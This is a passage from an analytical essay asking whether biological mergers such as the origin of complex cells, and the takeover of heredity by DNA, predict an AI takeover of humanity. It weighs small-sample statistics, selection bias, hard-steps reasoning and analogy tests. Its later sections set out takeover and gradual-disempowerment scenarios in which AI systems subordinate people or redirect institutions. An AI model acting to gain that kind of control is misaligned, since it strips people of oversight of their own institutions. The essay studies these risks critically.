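| Light-harvesting body of *Paulinella* | Cyanobacterium | Amoeba | 90 to 140 million years ago | Three known species |
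| Nitrogen-fixing organelle | Cyanobacterium | Alga | About 100 million years ago | A small group of marine algae |

The amoeba *Paulinella* supports Vermeij's argument. Biologists long thought the direct capture of a cyanobacterium had happened only once, until they recognised that *Paulinella* had captured a different one. Mills and colleagues argue that if *Paulinella* had lived and died out more than 540 million years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised its fossils as a separate case, and if it had left no fossils, there would be no evidence of it. The date of the merger is still uncertain, though Szathmáry put it at about 60 million years ago.

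The younger cases also show some of the steps that Szathmáry describes for plastids. In his sequence, the host first engulfs the guest. Genes then move from the guest to the host's nucleus, and the host eventually makes proteins that it sends into the guest and controls when the guest divides. *Paulinella* already sends proteins into its guest. The nitrogen-fixing organelle also receives proteins from its host and divides in step with the rest of the cell.

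In every case the guest became the subordinate partner, while its free-living relatives carried on elsewhere. Even complex guests lost their independence. Some eukaryotes got their plastids by capturing an alga, which was itself a eukaryotic cell with a nucleus and mitochondria, and Szathmáry describes the captor as having "enslaved" the other cell. These mergers are evidence against inferring from the late-mitochondrion account that the more complex partner always becomes dominant. It may matter more which cell is on the outside, because the outer cell controls what enters and when the inner cell divides.

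These extra cases are less independent than they look. The younger mergers all took place in cells that already had a nucleus, mitochondria and ways of moving proteins between compartments, and the nitrogen-fixing organelle's host also had a plastid. These hosts inherited much of what they needed to manage a symbiont, so the original merger may have made the later ones easier and pushed them towards the same outcome. Three of the four symbionts were also related to one another, since all three were cyanobacteria.

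The later mergers are therefore an uncertain guide to the first. Szathmáry pointed out in 2015 that biologists knew of only rare cases of bacteria living inside other bacteria, and of no archaeon with other microbes living inside it. An archaeon with a bacterium inside it would be the closest match to the origin of mitochondria.

Many partnerships also stop short of a merger. Mills and colleagues note that eukaryotes with bacteria or archaea living inside them are well known, and most of these microbes have not become organelles. Biologists could in principle count such partnerships and track them, which they cannot do for partnerships that failed two billion years ago. The count would still depend on how long a partnership must last to qualify, and on whether an unfinished one counts as a failure.

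The finding that the host always wins also depends on how biologists define an organelle. They generally call a guest an organelle only when the host supplies it with proteins, which already gives the host some control. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of many insects, manipulates how its hosts reproduce, in some species by killing male offspring. Biologists class it as a parasite or a symbiont, so it isn't on the list of organelles. A forecaster estimating how often the guest gains control would have to count cases like *Wolbachia* too.

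## What a handful of cases can tell us

Suppose a forecaster has settled which past cases to count and which of them ended in a takeover. With a single case, dividing takeovers by cases gives either 0 or 100 per cent, and nobody should be so sure after one example. Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, proposed a more cautious formula in the eighteenth century, the rule of succession. If s cases out of n ended in a takeover, the probability that the next one will is:

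(s + 1) / (n + 2)

One takeover in one case gives 2/3, and five in five give 6/7.

The rule follows from two assumptions, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains. The cases are independent and share a fixed underlying rate, and before seeing any of them the forecaster considers every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, which statisticians call a flat prior. After one takeover, each rate is credible in proportion to its size, so a rate of 80 per cent is four times as credible as one of 20 per cent. The estimate of 2/3 is the average of all the rates, weighted by credibility. It is very uncertain, because the middle 95 per cent of the forecaster's belief covers rates from about 16 to 99 per cent.

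### How much depends on the prior

Even with a flat prior, the forecaster starts out thinking a takeover is as likely as not, because the formula gives 1/2 when there are no cases. A sceptic might start at 10 per cent, for example by adding ten imaginary cases, one of them a takeover, to the real ones. The estimate becomes (s + 1) / (n + 10), which statisticians call using a Beta(1, 9) prior.

| Evidence | Estimate with a flat prior | Estimate with the sceptical prior |
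|---|---|---|
| No cases | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| One takeover in one case | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Five in five | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 20 in 20 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 150 in 150 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The first takeover widens the gap between the two forecasters' estimates, and after five in a row the gap is still wider than when they started. They need about 150 takeovers to agree to within five percentage points. We don't have that many ancient cases, so their estimates depend mostly on their priors.

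Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had similar trouble when it used Laplace's rule to forecast when AI would match human abilities. It reported "severe problems" and switched to a more general family of rules. As Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains, these rules treat each year as a trial and let the forecaster choose the probability of success in the first year. This makes the starting assumption explicit but doesn't remove the need to choose one.

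A flat prior also rules out ever concluding that takeovers always happen, because it spreads belief over infinitely many rates and leaves none for exactly 100 per cent. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Jeffreys, a statistician, suggested reserving some belief for the two extremes, "none" and "all". *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) credits Haldane, a biologist, with working out the consequences of such mixed priors in 1932. Suppose a forecaster chooses to put half of their belief on "always" and spreads the rest evenly. After five takeovers in five cases, the chance that the next case is an exception is 1 in 49, or 2 per cent. With a flat prior it is 14 per cent, and with the sceptical prior 60 per cent.

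### Related cases count for less

The calculations so far treat every case as independent, but cases with a shared history can depend on the same piece of luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom give the example of eyes in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the animals' common ancestor already had. If getting opsins took extraordinary luck, every later eye benefited from it, and counting the lineages that evolved eyes would not reveal it.

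Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If r is the correlation between cases, from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for cases that always end alike, then:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the four known mergers that produced organelles, the guest always became subordinate. But the guests and hosts were similar from one merger to the next, so the four cases are not independent evidence. Nobody has measured the correlation between them. If it were 0.5, the four cases would count as 1.6 independent ones. A sceptic who was 10 per cent confident that guests always become subordinate would then move to 22 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for four independent cases. At that correlation, no number of cases could count as more than two independent ones.

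### Choosing cases because a takeover happened

A more serious problem arises if the forecaster went looking for takeovers. Laplace's rule assumes that how a case ended had no effect on whether it got onto the list. Under that assumption, five takeovers in five cases are 59,049 times as probable if the true rate is 90 per cent as if it is 10 per cent. But someone who collects only takeovers will have a list made up entirely of takeovers whatever the true rate is, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The sceptic's estimate stays at 10 per cent, and that of the forecaster with the flat prior stays at 50 per cent, whether the list has five cases or 500.

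Selection often removes only some of the failed attempts from the record. Suppose takeovers are ten times as likely as failed attempts to leave a trace that someone notices. The odds of a takeover in the record are then ten times the true odds, so a true rate of 10 per cent would appear as 53 per cent. A forecaster who knew the factor of ten could correct for it, but for events billions of years old, nobody knows even roughly what the factor is.

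Selection also misleads people about causes. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) examines a popular explanation of why some poor countries industrialised quickly. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments kept tight control over workers, and concluded that this control helped economies grow. Barbara Geddes, a political scientist, scored a much larger set of developing countries for labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often, and the scores accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in growth. Her comparison could not prove that repression never helps growth, but it showed that the five success stories were not evidence that it does.

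The scholars had collected what Geddes calls "only half the information needed", because they knew what the successes had in common but not whether the failures shared it. Rainey and Hochberg's comparison between AI and the complex cell has the same gap. To learn whether dependence tends to cause mergers, biologists would also need to examine dependent partners that never merged, such as the cultured Asgard archaea and the microbes they rely on.

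Geddes also found that choosing cases by a trait that correlates with the outcome can be as bad as choosing them by the outcome itself. Among East Asian countries alone, repression seemed to explain 56 per cent of the variation in growth. But East Asia was the fastest-growing region, so scholars who chose it had in effect selected for high growth. People who study "major" transitions may do something similar, since a transition is more likely to seem major if the descendants of the organisms that underwent it are now everywhere.

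Including every known case doesn't necessarily remove bias. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, show that even a study of all existing countries can be biased, because some states did not survive and the cause under study may have affected which ones did. The problem would be worse in a complete census of living lineages than in any list of countries, because most lineages that ever lived are extinct.

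### The missing failures

To work out a success rate from a list of takeovers, a forecaster also needs to know how many attempts failed. Four successful mergers would mean a rate of 50 per cent if four others failed, but 1 per cent if 396 others did. What counts as a failure depends on the precedent.

Failed replacements of one hereditary material by another would be molecules that began to copy themselves or carry inherited differences, but then disappeared or never displaced the material already in use. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* describes a speculative example. Genetic systems with a different number of chemical letters, or code words of a different length, may have formed more readily than the one life now uses, but may have evolved more slowly or been unable to support much complexity. If such systems existed, they left no descendants for biologists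 to count.

For mergers, the failures are symbioses in which the partners separated, one killed the other, or both died. Counting living partnerships would give a rate only for modern cells. Invasive species are the most promising comparison, because ecologists can count failed introductions and sometimes introduce species to experimental plots and watch native ones repel them. This is a good reason to prefer invasions to ancient mergers for estimating how often a newcomer displaces a resident.

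The number of attempts matters in another way. The chance of at least one success in N independent attempts, each with probability p, is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and archaea are alive today. If 10³⁰ microbes each had one chance in 10³⁰ of starting a lasting merger, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63 per cent. The eukaryotic cell may therefore have come from a kind of merger that was almost certain to fail on any given attempt. How the precedent applies to AI depends on how many attempts there will be. If human civilisation merges with AI only once or not at all, the chance per attempt is what matters, and we can infer little about that chance from one success among so many microbes. If thousands of companies and millions of AI systems each count as an attempt, even a small chance per attempt might be enough for one to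 succeed.

### Life's early start and the people who noticed it

A case can be biased even when nobody chose it. Anyone who asks how easily life begins will find that it began on their own planet, whether it arises on every suitable planet or on one planet in a trillion. This observer selection effect applies to every event that had to happen before anyone could exist to study it.

Researchers have thought harder about the origin of life than about any other ancient event. It is not a takeover, but their methods also apply to the complex cell and to DNA. Optimists usually argue that life must start easily because it appeared soon after the Earth became habitable. The astrophysicists David Spiegel and Edwin Turner tested this argument in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011). They treat the origin of life as an event with a constant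 chance of happening in any given period, and allow for the fact that it had to happen early enough to leave time for people to evolve.

Let a be the time between the Earth becoming habitable and the first sign of life, and b the longest that gap could have been while still leaving time for people to evolve by now. If life starts very easily, it would almost certainly have appeared within a. If life starts extremely rarely, but did start in time, it is equally likely to have started at any moment within b, so the chance that it appeared within a is a/b. The likelihood ratio in favour of life starting easily is therefore about b/a.

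On Spiegel and Turner's optimistic figures, life took 0.2 billion years to arise and could have taken up to 3 billion, which gives a ratio of 15. On their conservative figures, it took 0.8 billion years and could have taken only up to 0.9 billion, which gives a ratio of 1.1 and so almost no evidence. Even a ratio of 15 does not rule out rare life, because the ratio stops rising once the rival theory makes life rare enough. A one-in-a-trillion chance fits the early start just as well as a one-in-a-million chance does. Spiegel and Turner tried three priors that seemed reasonable, and each largely determined the conclusion.

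The astronomer David Kipping reanalysed the same dates in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020). Spiegel and Turner had fixed the time that intelligence needs to evolve at a few chosen values, but Kipping estimated it together with the rate at which life begins. He also looked for a minimum likelihood ratio that would hold under any prior beliefs about those rates. Undisputed microfossils gave at least 2.8 to 1 in favour of life starting quickly, and more disputed traces of carbon gave 8.7 to 1. He found odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare.

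*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) uses the new estimate that the last universal common ancestor lived 4.2 billion years ago, which raises the ratio in favor of life starting quickly to 13 to 1. Kipping takes the Earth to be habitable for complex life for about 5.3 billion years in all, and the ancestor lived about 0.2 billion years into that period. If life and intelligence were both very slow to arise but had to fit into the same period, life would tend to come in the earlier part of it, and the chance that it came within the first 0.2 billion years would be about 1 in 13. If life starts quickly, that chance is close to 1.

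A ratio of 13 passes the usual threshold of 10 for strong evidence, but someone who thought the odds were 100 to 1 against a quick start should now think there is only about a 12 per cent chance of one. Kipping adds that the date of the common ancestor may be wrong, and that planets like the early Earth may be rare.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) shows that Kipping's approach and an earlier, more pessimistic one by Brewer are compatible, because they treat different parts of the same evidence as already known. It also works out what follows from human existence alone. Suppose there are a million suitable planets. Observers are practically certain to exist somewhere, whether each planet's chance of producing them is one in two or one in 10,000. Their existence becomes surprising only when that chance falls well below one in a million. At one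 in 100 million, there would be a 1 per cent chance of any observers existing. So human existence is evidence against the view that observers are unlikely to arise anywhere, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they are common.

### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used observer selection to argue that human-like life is rare. People appeared when the Sun was about halfway through its ten-billion-year life. Carter saw no reason why evolution should take about as long as a star lasts, since the two processes are unrelated. If intelligence normally evolved much faster than that, people should have appeared much earlier in Earth's history. He concluded that it normally takes much longer than a star's lifetime. On most planets, the star would then die before intelligence evolved, and observers would exist only where evolution was unusually quick, usually with little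 time to spare.

Carter attributed the delay to a few "hard steps", each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the time available. Suppose n such steps all happened anyway. Their dates will then be scattered like n points dropped at random on a line, which on average cut it into n + 1 equal pieces. The last piece is the time left after observers appear:

average time left = total time / (n + 1)

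With five billion habitable years left out of ten, the formula suggests one hard step. Climate models now suggest that the Earth will become too hot for complex life much sooner, with about 0.9 billion years left out of 5.3 billion, which raises the formula's estimate to about five steps. Other researchers have proposed four, five or six, and one found that the dates are consistent with as many as 12.

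Hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly over time, even if one is a thousand times less likely than another. The very long wait before complex cells appeared would then be poor evidence of how much harder they were to evolve than, say, the genetic code. More hard steps also make life's early start less surprising, because the first of five steps has to come early. By the reasoning behind Kipping's figure, five hard steps would make the chance of such an early start about 1 in 6, and the ratio would fall from 13 to under 6.

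Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, put Carter's argument into a statistical model. They considered up to four transitions (the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence). The typical waiting time for each could be anywhere from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years, with every order of magnitude equally likely beforehand. In a model with only two transitions, life and intelligence, the prior probability that intelligence had more than a 1 per cent chance of evolving before the Earth became uninhabitable was 42 per cent. Once they included the dates of the transitions, that probability fell to under 3 per cent.

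The result depends heavily on how rare the prior allows a transition to be. The dates rule out very short waiting times, but they cannot distinguish a waiting time of a trillion years from one of a billion trillion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate what evidence would exclude waiting times of more than a trillion years. A second, independent origin of complex cells would be enough, because a transition that slow is very unlikely to happen twice on one planet, but fossils of complex cells from three billion years ago would not. By their count, multicellular life has evolved more than 40 times, which easily excludes such long waiting times for that transition.

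Mills and colleagues dispute the premise that only bad luck could have delayed humans. Humans need more than half of today's level of oxygen, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of the Earth's history to date had passed. On this account, humans appeared late because the Earth could not have supported them earlier. Complex cells needed far less oxygen, but still more than there was before about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Kay and colleagues use a molecular clock to estimate that the merger with the bacterium was under way by about 2.2 billion years ago. If both dates are right, the merger followed fairly soon after it became possible, which is some evidence that it was not extraordinarily hard.

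Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tried a version of this idea, in which the last two transitions could not happen until there was enough oxygen. This made faster rates more credible, but more than 60 per cent of the probability still went to rates that gave intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to hard steps but do not claim to have refuted them, and researchers cannot yet tell from the evidence which explanation is right. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that the origin of complex cells was a freak accident or that it was inevitable.

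These inferences also depend on an unresolved philosophical dispute over the self-indication assumption. Some philosophers hold that people should favour theories on which many observers exist, simply because they themselves exist. Shulman and Bostrom consider a theory on which intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and another on which it evolves on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Under the assumption, anyone who began undecided should consider the first theory 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, and hardly any biological evidence could outweigh that. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that the assumption would overturn their result, but object that it also makes an enormous or infinite universe practically certain before any astronomical evidence is considered. Brewer and colleagues also reject such sweeping conclusions.

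### What selection blocks and what it leaves

Observer selection affects both of the main precedents for an AI takeover, the origin of complex cells and the origin of DNA, because both are in human ancestry. It does not distort the evidence from events that people could have existed without. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats use to find their way in the dark. Suppose it evolves either on 1 per cent of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it on Earth then multiplies the odds of the second possibility relative to the first by 100.

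The amoeba *Paulinella* and the alga with a nitrogen-fixing organelle are better evidence than the mitochondrion that mergers can happen fairly readily, because neither is a human ancestor and people would presumably exist without them. However, they show this only for hosts that are already complex.

| Inference | Does it survive selection? |
|---|---|
| One free-living organism can become a permanent part of another. | Yes. One case is enough, however anyone came to choose it. |
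| Mergers like the one that produced complex cells are common, because one is in human ancestry. | No. People would find it in their ancestry however rare such mergers were. |
| Every case on a list of takeovers was a takeover, so takeovers are usual. | No. The list would look the same at any rate. |
| Dependence causes merger, because the partners that merged were dependent. | No, unless dependent partners merge more often than others do. |
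| Complex cells can capture bacteria without extraordinary luck. | Largely. It happened more than once, including in lineages that people did not need. |
| When two cells merge, the guest usually becomes subordinate. | Partly. A list of mergers is the right sample for this question, but the cases are few and related. |

The last inference shows why the forecaster's exact question matters. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, notes that disputes about bias often come from disagreement over the appropriate frame of comparison. A list that contains only mergers is useless for estimating how often partners merge, but it is a reasonable place to look for what happens to them afterwards, as long as the definition of a merger does not already specify that outcome. Observer selection need not distort the evidence on outcomes either, unless complex life could have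 evolved only if the host ended up in control. Rainey's warning that humans might become subordinate is about what happens after a merger, so the missing failures matter less to it than to the prediction that a merger will happen.

### What one case can establish

Despite these problems, small samples are still useful. A single data point is "certainly not devoid of information", as Kipping puts it, and one case can refute the belief that an event is impossible. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that no organism can ever permanently absorb another, and otherwise has no idea how often it happens. They start with a 5 per cent estimate that the next case will be an absorption. Seeing an absorption in a case drawn at random raises that estimate to 67 per cent. Even a case that somebody picked because it was an absorption raises it to 50 per cent, because it shows that absorption is possible.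 The picked case would not change the estimate of someone who already knew that.

Moravec made the same kind of argument about intelligence. In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, he compares thinking machines to aircraft, since birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it. People could draw that conclusion without knowing how often flight evolves. But they could not tell from birds when they would fly, or whether their machines would have flapping wings.

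A single case can also support a confident estimate if there is good reason to think that all cases of its kind behave alike. A chemist who doesn't know the melting point of copper can learn it from one pure sample, because they know that every pure sample melts at the same temperature. Similarly, a forecaster might be sure that takeovers of some kind happen either nearly always or nearly never, without knowing which. They can represent this belief by adding a tenth of an imaginary takeover and a tenth of an imaginary failure to the real cases. Their estimate then starts at 50 per cent, as it would with a flat prior. If one randomly chosen case turns out to be a takeover, the estimate rises to 92 per cent, compared with 67 per cent under the flat prior.

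That confidence has to come from knowing the mechanism. Laplace illustrated his rule with the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it always has. Anyone who knows that the Earth rotates is far more confident of tomorrow's sunrise than a count of past sunrises would make them, and also knows what would have to change for the sun not to rise.

Biologists have part of such a mechanism for the complex cell. A host could contain many bacteria. When one burst, its DNA could enter the host's chromosomes, and the host could survive with the rest. Genes had far fewer chances to move the other way, because when a host burst, its bacteria lost their host. Over many generations, the host would tend to end up with most of the genes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that the same flow of DNA could have killed early hosts by disrupting their genes, so the mechanism helps explain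 which partner gained control in the lineages that survived, but not how many survived.

Researchers can test each part of that explanation in living cells without knowing how many ancient mergers failed. For instance, they can measure how often DNA from an organelle enters the nucleus. A forecaster who understood the whole mechanism could ask whether anything plays the part of the bursting guest when people come to depend on AI, which is easier to answer than how often mergers end with the host in control.

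## Whether a lesson from cells carries over to AI

Even if biologists worked out exactly how the host gained control of its mitochondria, a forecaster would still have to show by analogy that something similar could happen between people and AI. Arguing by analogy means reasoning that because two things are alike in some ways, a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too.

Arguments from analogy can go well or badly. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the Sun and spin on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that these planets had inhabitants. In 1934 a pharmacologist gave mice a new compound, meperidine, and their tails curled into an S shape, which researchers had seen before only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might share morphine's other effects, and it turned out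 to be a good painkiller.

### What makes an analogy good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy, because some similarities are irrelevant and others make the conclusion less likely. In one of its examples, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which might suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars because cold works against life.

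In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test. She distinguished the similarities between two things (horizontal relations) from the links among each one's features (vertical relations). Her causal condition requires that the vertical relations in the familiar case be causal, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of causes could operate in the new case. She also required that no known difference affect anything essential to the comparison. For example, physicists had developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. Hesse thought the comparison became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

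The philosopher Paul Bartha thought these conditions were on the right track but too strict. He gave the example of Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed 12 properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. Franklin was right, although he knew of no cause connecting the 12 properties to the attraction. Bartha also objected that nobody can say which differences are essential without knowing what the analogy is meant to prove.

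In his 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha replaced Hesse's conditions with two of his own. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the familiar case between the shared features and the feature being inferred. The second, potential for generalisation, requires reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no known critical difference that would break it. To apply the test, a critic works out why the outcome happened in the familiar case, lists the features that this explanation needs, and checks whether the new case lacks any of them.

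The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each analogy works because of particular facts. For example, Galileo could infer mountains on the Moon from points of light beyond the edge of the sunlit part because light and shadow behave the same way there as on Earth. Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formula exists, so his conditions can identify which facts the argument depends on but can't establish how probable an AI takeover is.

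### Testing an argument from DNA

Someone might argue by analogy with DNA that AI will probably take over people's central role. RNA gave rise to DNA, which then took over the storage of hereditary information, and people have likewise given rise to AI, which is taking over more and more of their mental work.

Applying Bartha's test means asking why DNA displaced RNA. In the standard account, cells with DNA eventually left more descendants than cells without it, because DNA is more stable and allows longer genomes. The competition was between whole cells, and each successful cell contained both molecules. The analogy holds only if people and AI are both parts of something that competes with others of its kind.

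The argument from DNA depends on competition, so it applies to companies and countries but not to humanity as a whole, which has no rivals. A company that gives its work to AI may outcompete one that keeps its staff. The argument therefore fits gradual disempowerment, in which competing organisations stop needing people, better than it fits a revolt by machines.

The most important difference is that RNA could not do anything about its replacement. People own companies, vote and write the laws under which companies compete, so they can change which companies succeed. This might keep competition from leading to displacement, but it might not if people lose their influence as their work becomes less valuable. The outcome depends on politics and economics, so it can't be inferred from what happened to RNA.

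### Testing an argument from the complex cell

The argument from eukaryogenesis is that two microbes came to depend on each other, then merged, and one lost control. People and AI are coming to depend on each other, so the same may happen to them.

Biologists have proposed several causes for the bacterium's loss of control. One is the one-way flow of DNA from burst bacteria into the host's chromosomes. Another, from *Comparing Early Eukaryotic Integration of Mitochondria and Chloroplasts*, is that the bacterium supplied plenty of energy but also produced reactive oxygen close to its own genes, so selection favoured moving those genes to the nucleus, a "safe-haven". In both explanations, the bacterium lost control because its genes ended up in the host's chromosomes.

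People's skills might be moving into AI systems, though their genes are not. Suppose a company trains an AI system on the work of its accountants and then stops hiring accountants. After a generation, nobody at the company could do the accounts without the system. Each handover would save money and be expensive to reverse, which resembles the one-way flow of genes. Unlike a mitochondrion's lost genes, however, lost skills can return. People can learn accounting from books or from the AI system itself, and a government could require companies to keep some human accountants.

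The table compares the two ancient cases with people and AI on seven features.

| Feature | RNA and DNA | Archaeon and bacterium | People and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Cells copy their genomes when they divide | Each partner first reproduced alone | People mostly decide which AI systems to copy |
| Inheritance | From parent cell to daughter cell | From parent cell to daughter cell, with some genes moving between partners | AI systems can inherit what earlier ones learned and borrow from unrelated ones |
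| Variation | Mostly accidental | Mostly accidental | Mostly deliberate |
| Shared resources | One cell's energy and raw materials | One cell's energy and raw materials, after the merger | Electricity, land and money, which people and AI systems can also get separately |
| Dependence | Each needs the other | Neither can now live alone | AI needs people to build and power it, but people could survive without AI |
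| Foresight | None | None | People can anticipate a loss of control and try to prevent it |
| Speed | Unknown | Hundreds of millions of years or more | New versions within months or years |

Most of these differences do not invalidate the analogy by themselves. Deliberate variation, for example, could lead to the same result as accidental variation. Foresight is the most serious difference, because it gives people a chance to notice a harmful trend and stop it. Rainey and Hochberg accept that people have this power. According to a press release on idw, a German science news service, about their article, a merger will depend less on technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship.

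### What foresight does to speed and direction

Biologists' mathematical theory of evolution assumes that nobody plans the changes. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adapts this theory to AI systems that design their successors. In this version, at least at first, people control which systems get computing power and so which lineages grow, but the programs determine what their descendants are like.

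*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how fast a population adjusts to a changed environment under three kinds of evolution. In Darwinian evolution, individuals with the right inherited behaviour slowly become more common, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest in the long run and Darwinian evolution is the slowest.

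Their model has an environment with two possible states. In each generation, only the individuals whose behaviour suits the current state reproduce. If one state occurs with probability p, and a share f of the lineage behaves in the way that suits it, the lineage grows fastest over the long run when f equals p. At any other value, the growth it loses per generation, measured as a logarithm, is:

loss = p log(p / f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − f))

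If the state occurs 80 per cent of the time but only half of the lineage has the behaviour that suits it, the formula gives a loss of 0.19, which means that the lineage grows about 18 per cent less in each generation than it could. If the agents direct their own evolution but evaluate themselves against a mistaken target of 30 per cent, their scores improve as they move from 50 per cent towards 30, but the real shortfall in growth rises from 18 to 41 per cent. Testing more variants only gets them to the wrong target sooner. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct such an error, because it acts on real results, but that the correction may be slow.

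The long history of eukaryogenesis is therefore no reason to expect AI to change slowly. Foresight does not guarantee a good result, because planners who measure the wrong thing can reach a bad one faster than blind evolution would.

### Which part AI would play

A forecaster also has to decide which part of the cell AI corresponds to. The archaeon was on the outside, its chromosomes ended up with most of the genes, and its side gained control. Biologists can call it the host or connect it with the nucleus without deciding whether its position or its genes gave it control. Human society came first and surrounds AI, like the host, but AI may end up handling most of the information, like the nucleus.

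| AI's part | Reason for the comparison | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrion | AI is a newcomer inside human society | People stay in charge, and AI becomes a dependent part |
| Host | AI-run organisations take people in and replace them when they leave | People live inside systems that they do not control |
| Nucleus | AI stores and directs information | People are essential but subordinate |
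| Virus | AI enters human institutions and redirects them | The institutions survive but stop serving people |

Writers have used several of these comparisons, sometimes within one article. Rainey imagines a society in which parents pass AI on to their children as cells pass on mitochondria, so AI is the inner partner. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, he compares AI to the nucleus and humans to mitochondria. He also gives the example of companies that store their routines in AI and recruit new staff for each copy, in which AI is more like the host.

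The same precedent can also sound reassuring. *Why Humans and AI Must Co-Evolve into a Single Organism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that of five possible futures, only a true partnership would last. Its model is the mitochondrion and the cell, which it describes as sharing power. But the mitochondrion is subordinate to the cell, so the pair is a strange model for a partnership in which people keep their share of power.

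Biologists disagree about the role each organism played in the origin of eukaryotic cells. In *Eukaryogenesis: The Rise of an Emergent Superorganism*, Philip Bell (2022) challenges the mainstream account by proposing that the nucleus descends from a virus. In his version, the virus colonised an archaeon and reprogrammed it, and a bacterium then entered and also came under the virus's control. The archaeon's genome eventually disappeared. If Bell is right, the original host lost control of the cell, and the precedent becomes a warning about intruders.

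Bartha's test suggests matching people and AI to the two sides of the ancient cell merger according to whatever caused one side to gain control. If that cause was the one-way flow of genes, the losing side was the one that existed in many replaceable copies inside the other. A company can replace one employee or switch off one copy of an AI system and carry on. Both people and AI therefore fit the losing side, so even a complete explanation of the merger would not settle which side each one corresponds to.

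### Domestication as a rival precedent

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. They argue that AI resembles a domesticated animal more than a wild one. They point out that dogs also meet the basic conditions for natural selection, yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or stopping them from breeding.

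To explain the difference, they use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces. Each dimension is a way evolution can be more or less typical of natural selection. One dimension is how accurately individuals copy themselves, and another is how far their success depends on their own characteristics rather than luck. Wild animals are close to the typical end on most dimensions. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they spread but do not mutate.

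Boudry and Friederich place AI well away from the typical end. Developers borrow ideas from competitors, so AI lineages mix, whereas animals inherit their genes almost entirely from their parents. AI can also change in large leaps, because engineers redesign whole systems. The most important difference for Boudry and Friederich is that intelligent people choose which systems survive. They expect blind selection to produce selfishness, since almost any wild animal does better by protecting itself and gathering resources, but they see no reason to expect selfishness when the people selecting want something else.

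They define domestication by who controls reproduction. If people decide which animals breed, the animals are domesticated, and if the animals escape and choose their own mates, they become feral. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and retire. Domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

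Hendrycks also argues that competition will push companies towards riskier AI. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines and nuclear power companies compete too, and both industries have become much safer. Passengers avoid airlines with bad safety records, and regulators punish failures. But Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate. A nuclear reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, whereas a general-purpose AI system has countless uses. Engineers also understand reactors far better than the inner workings of AI systems.

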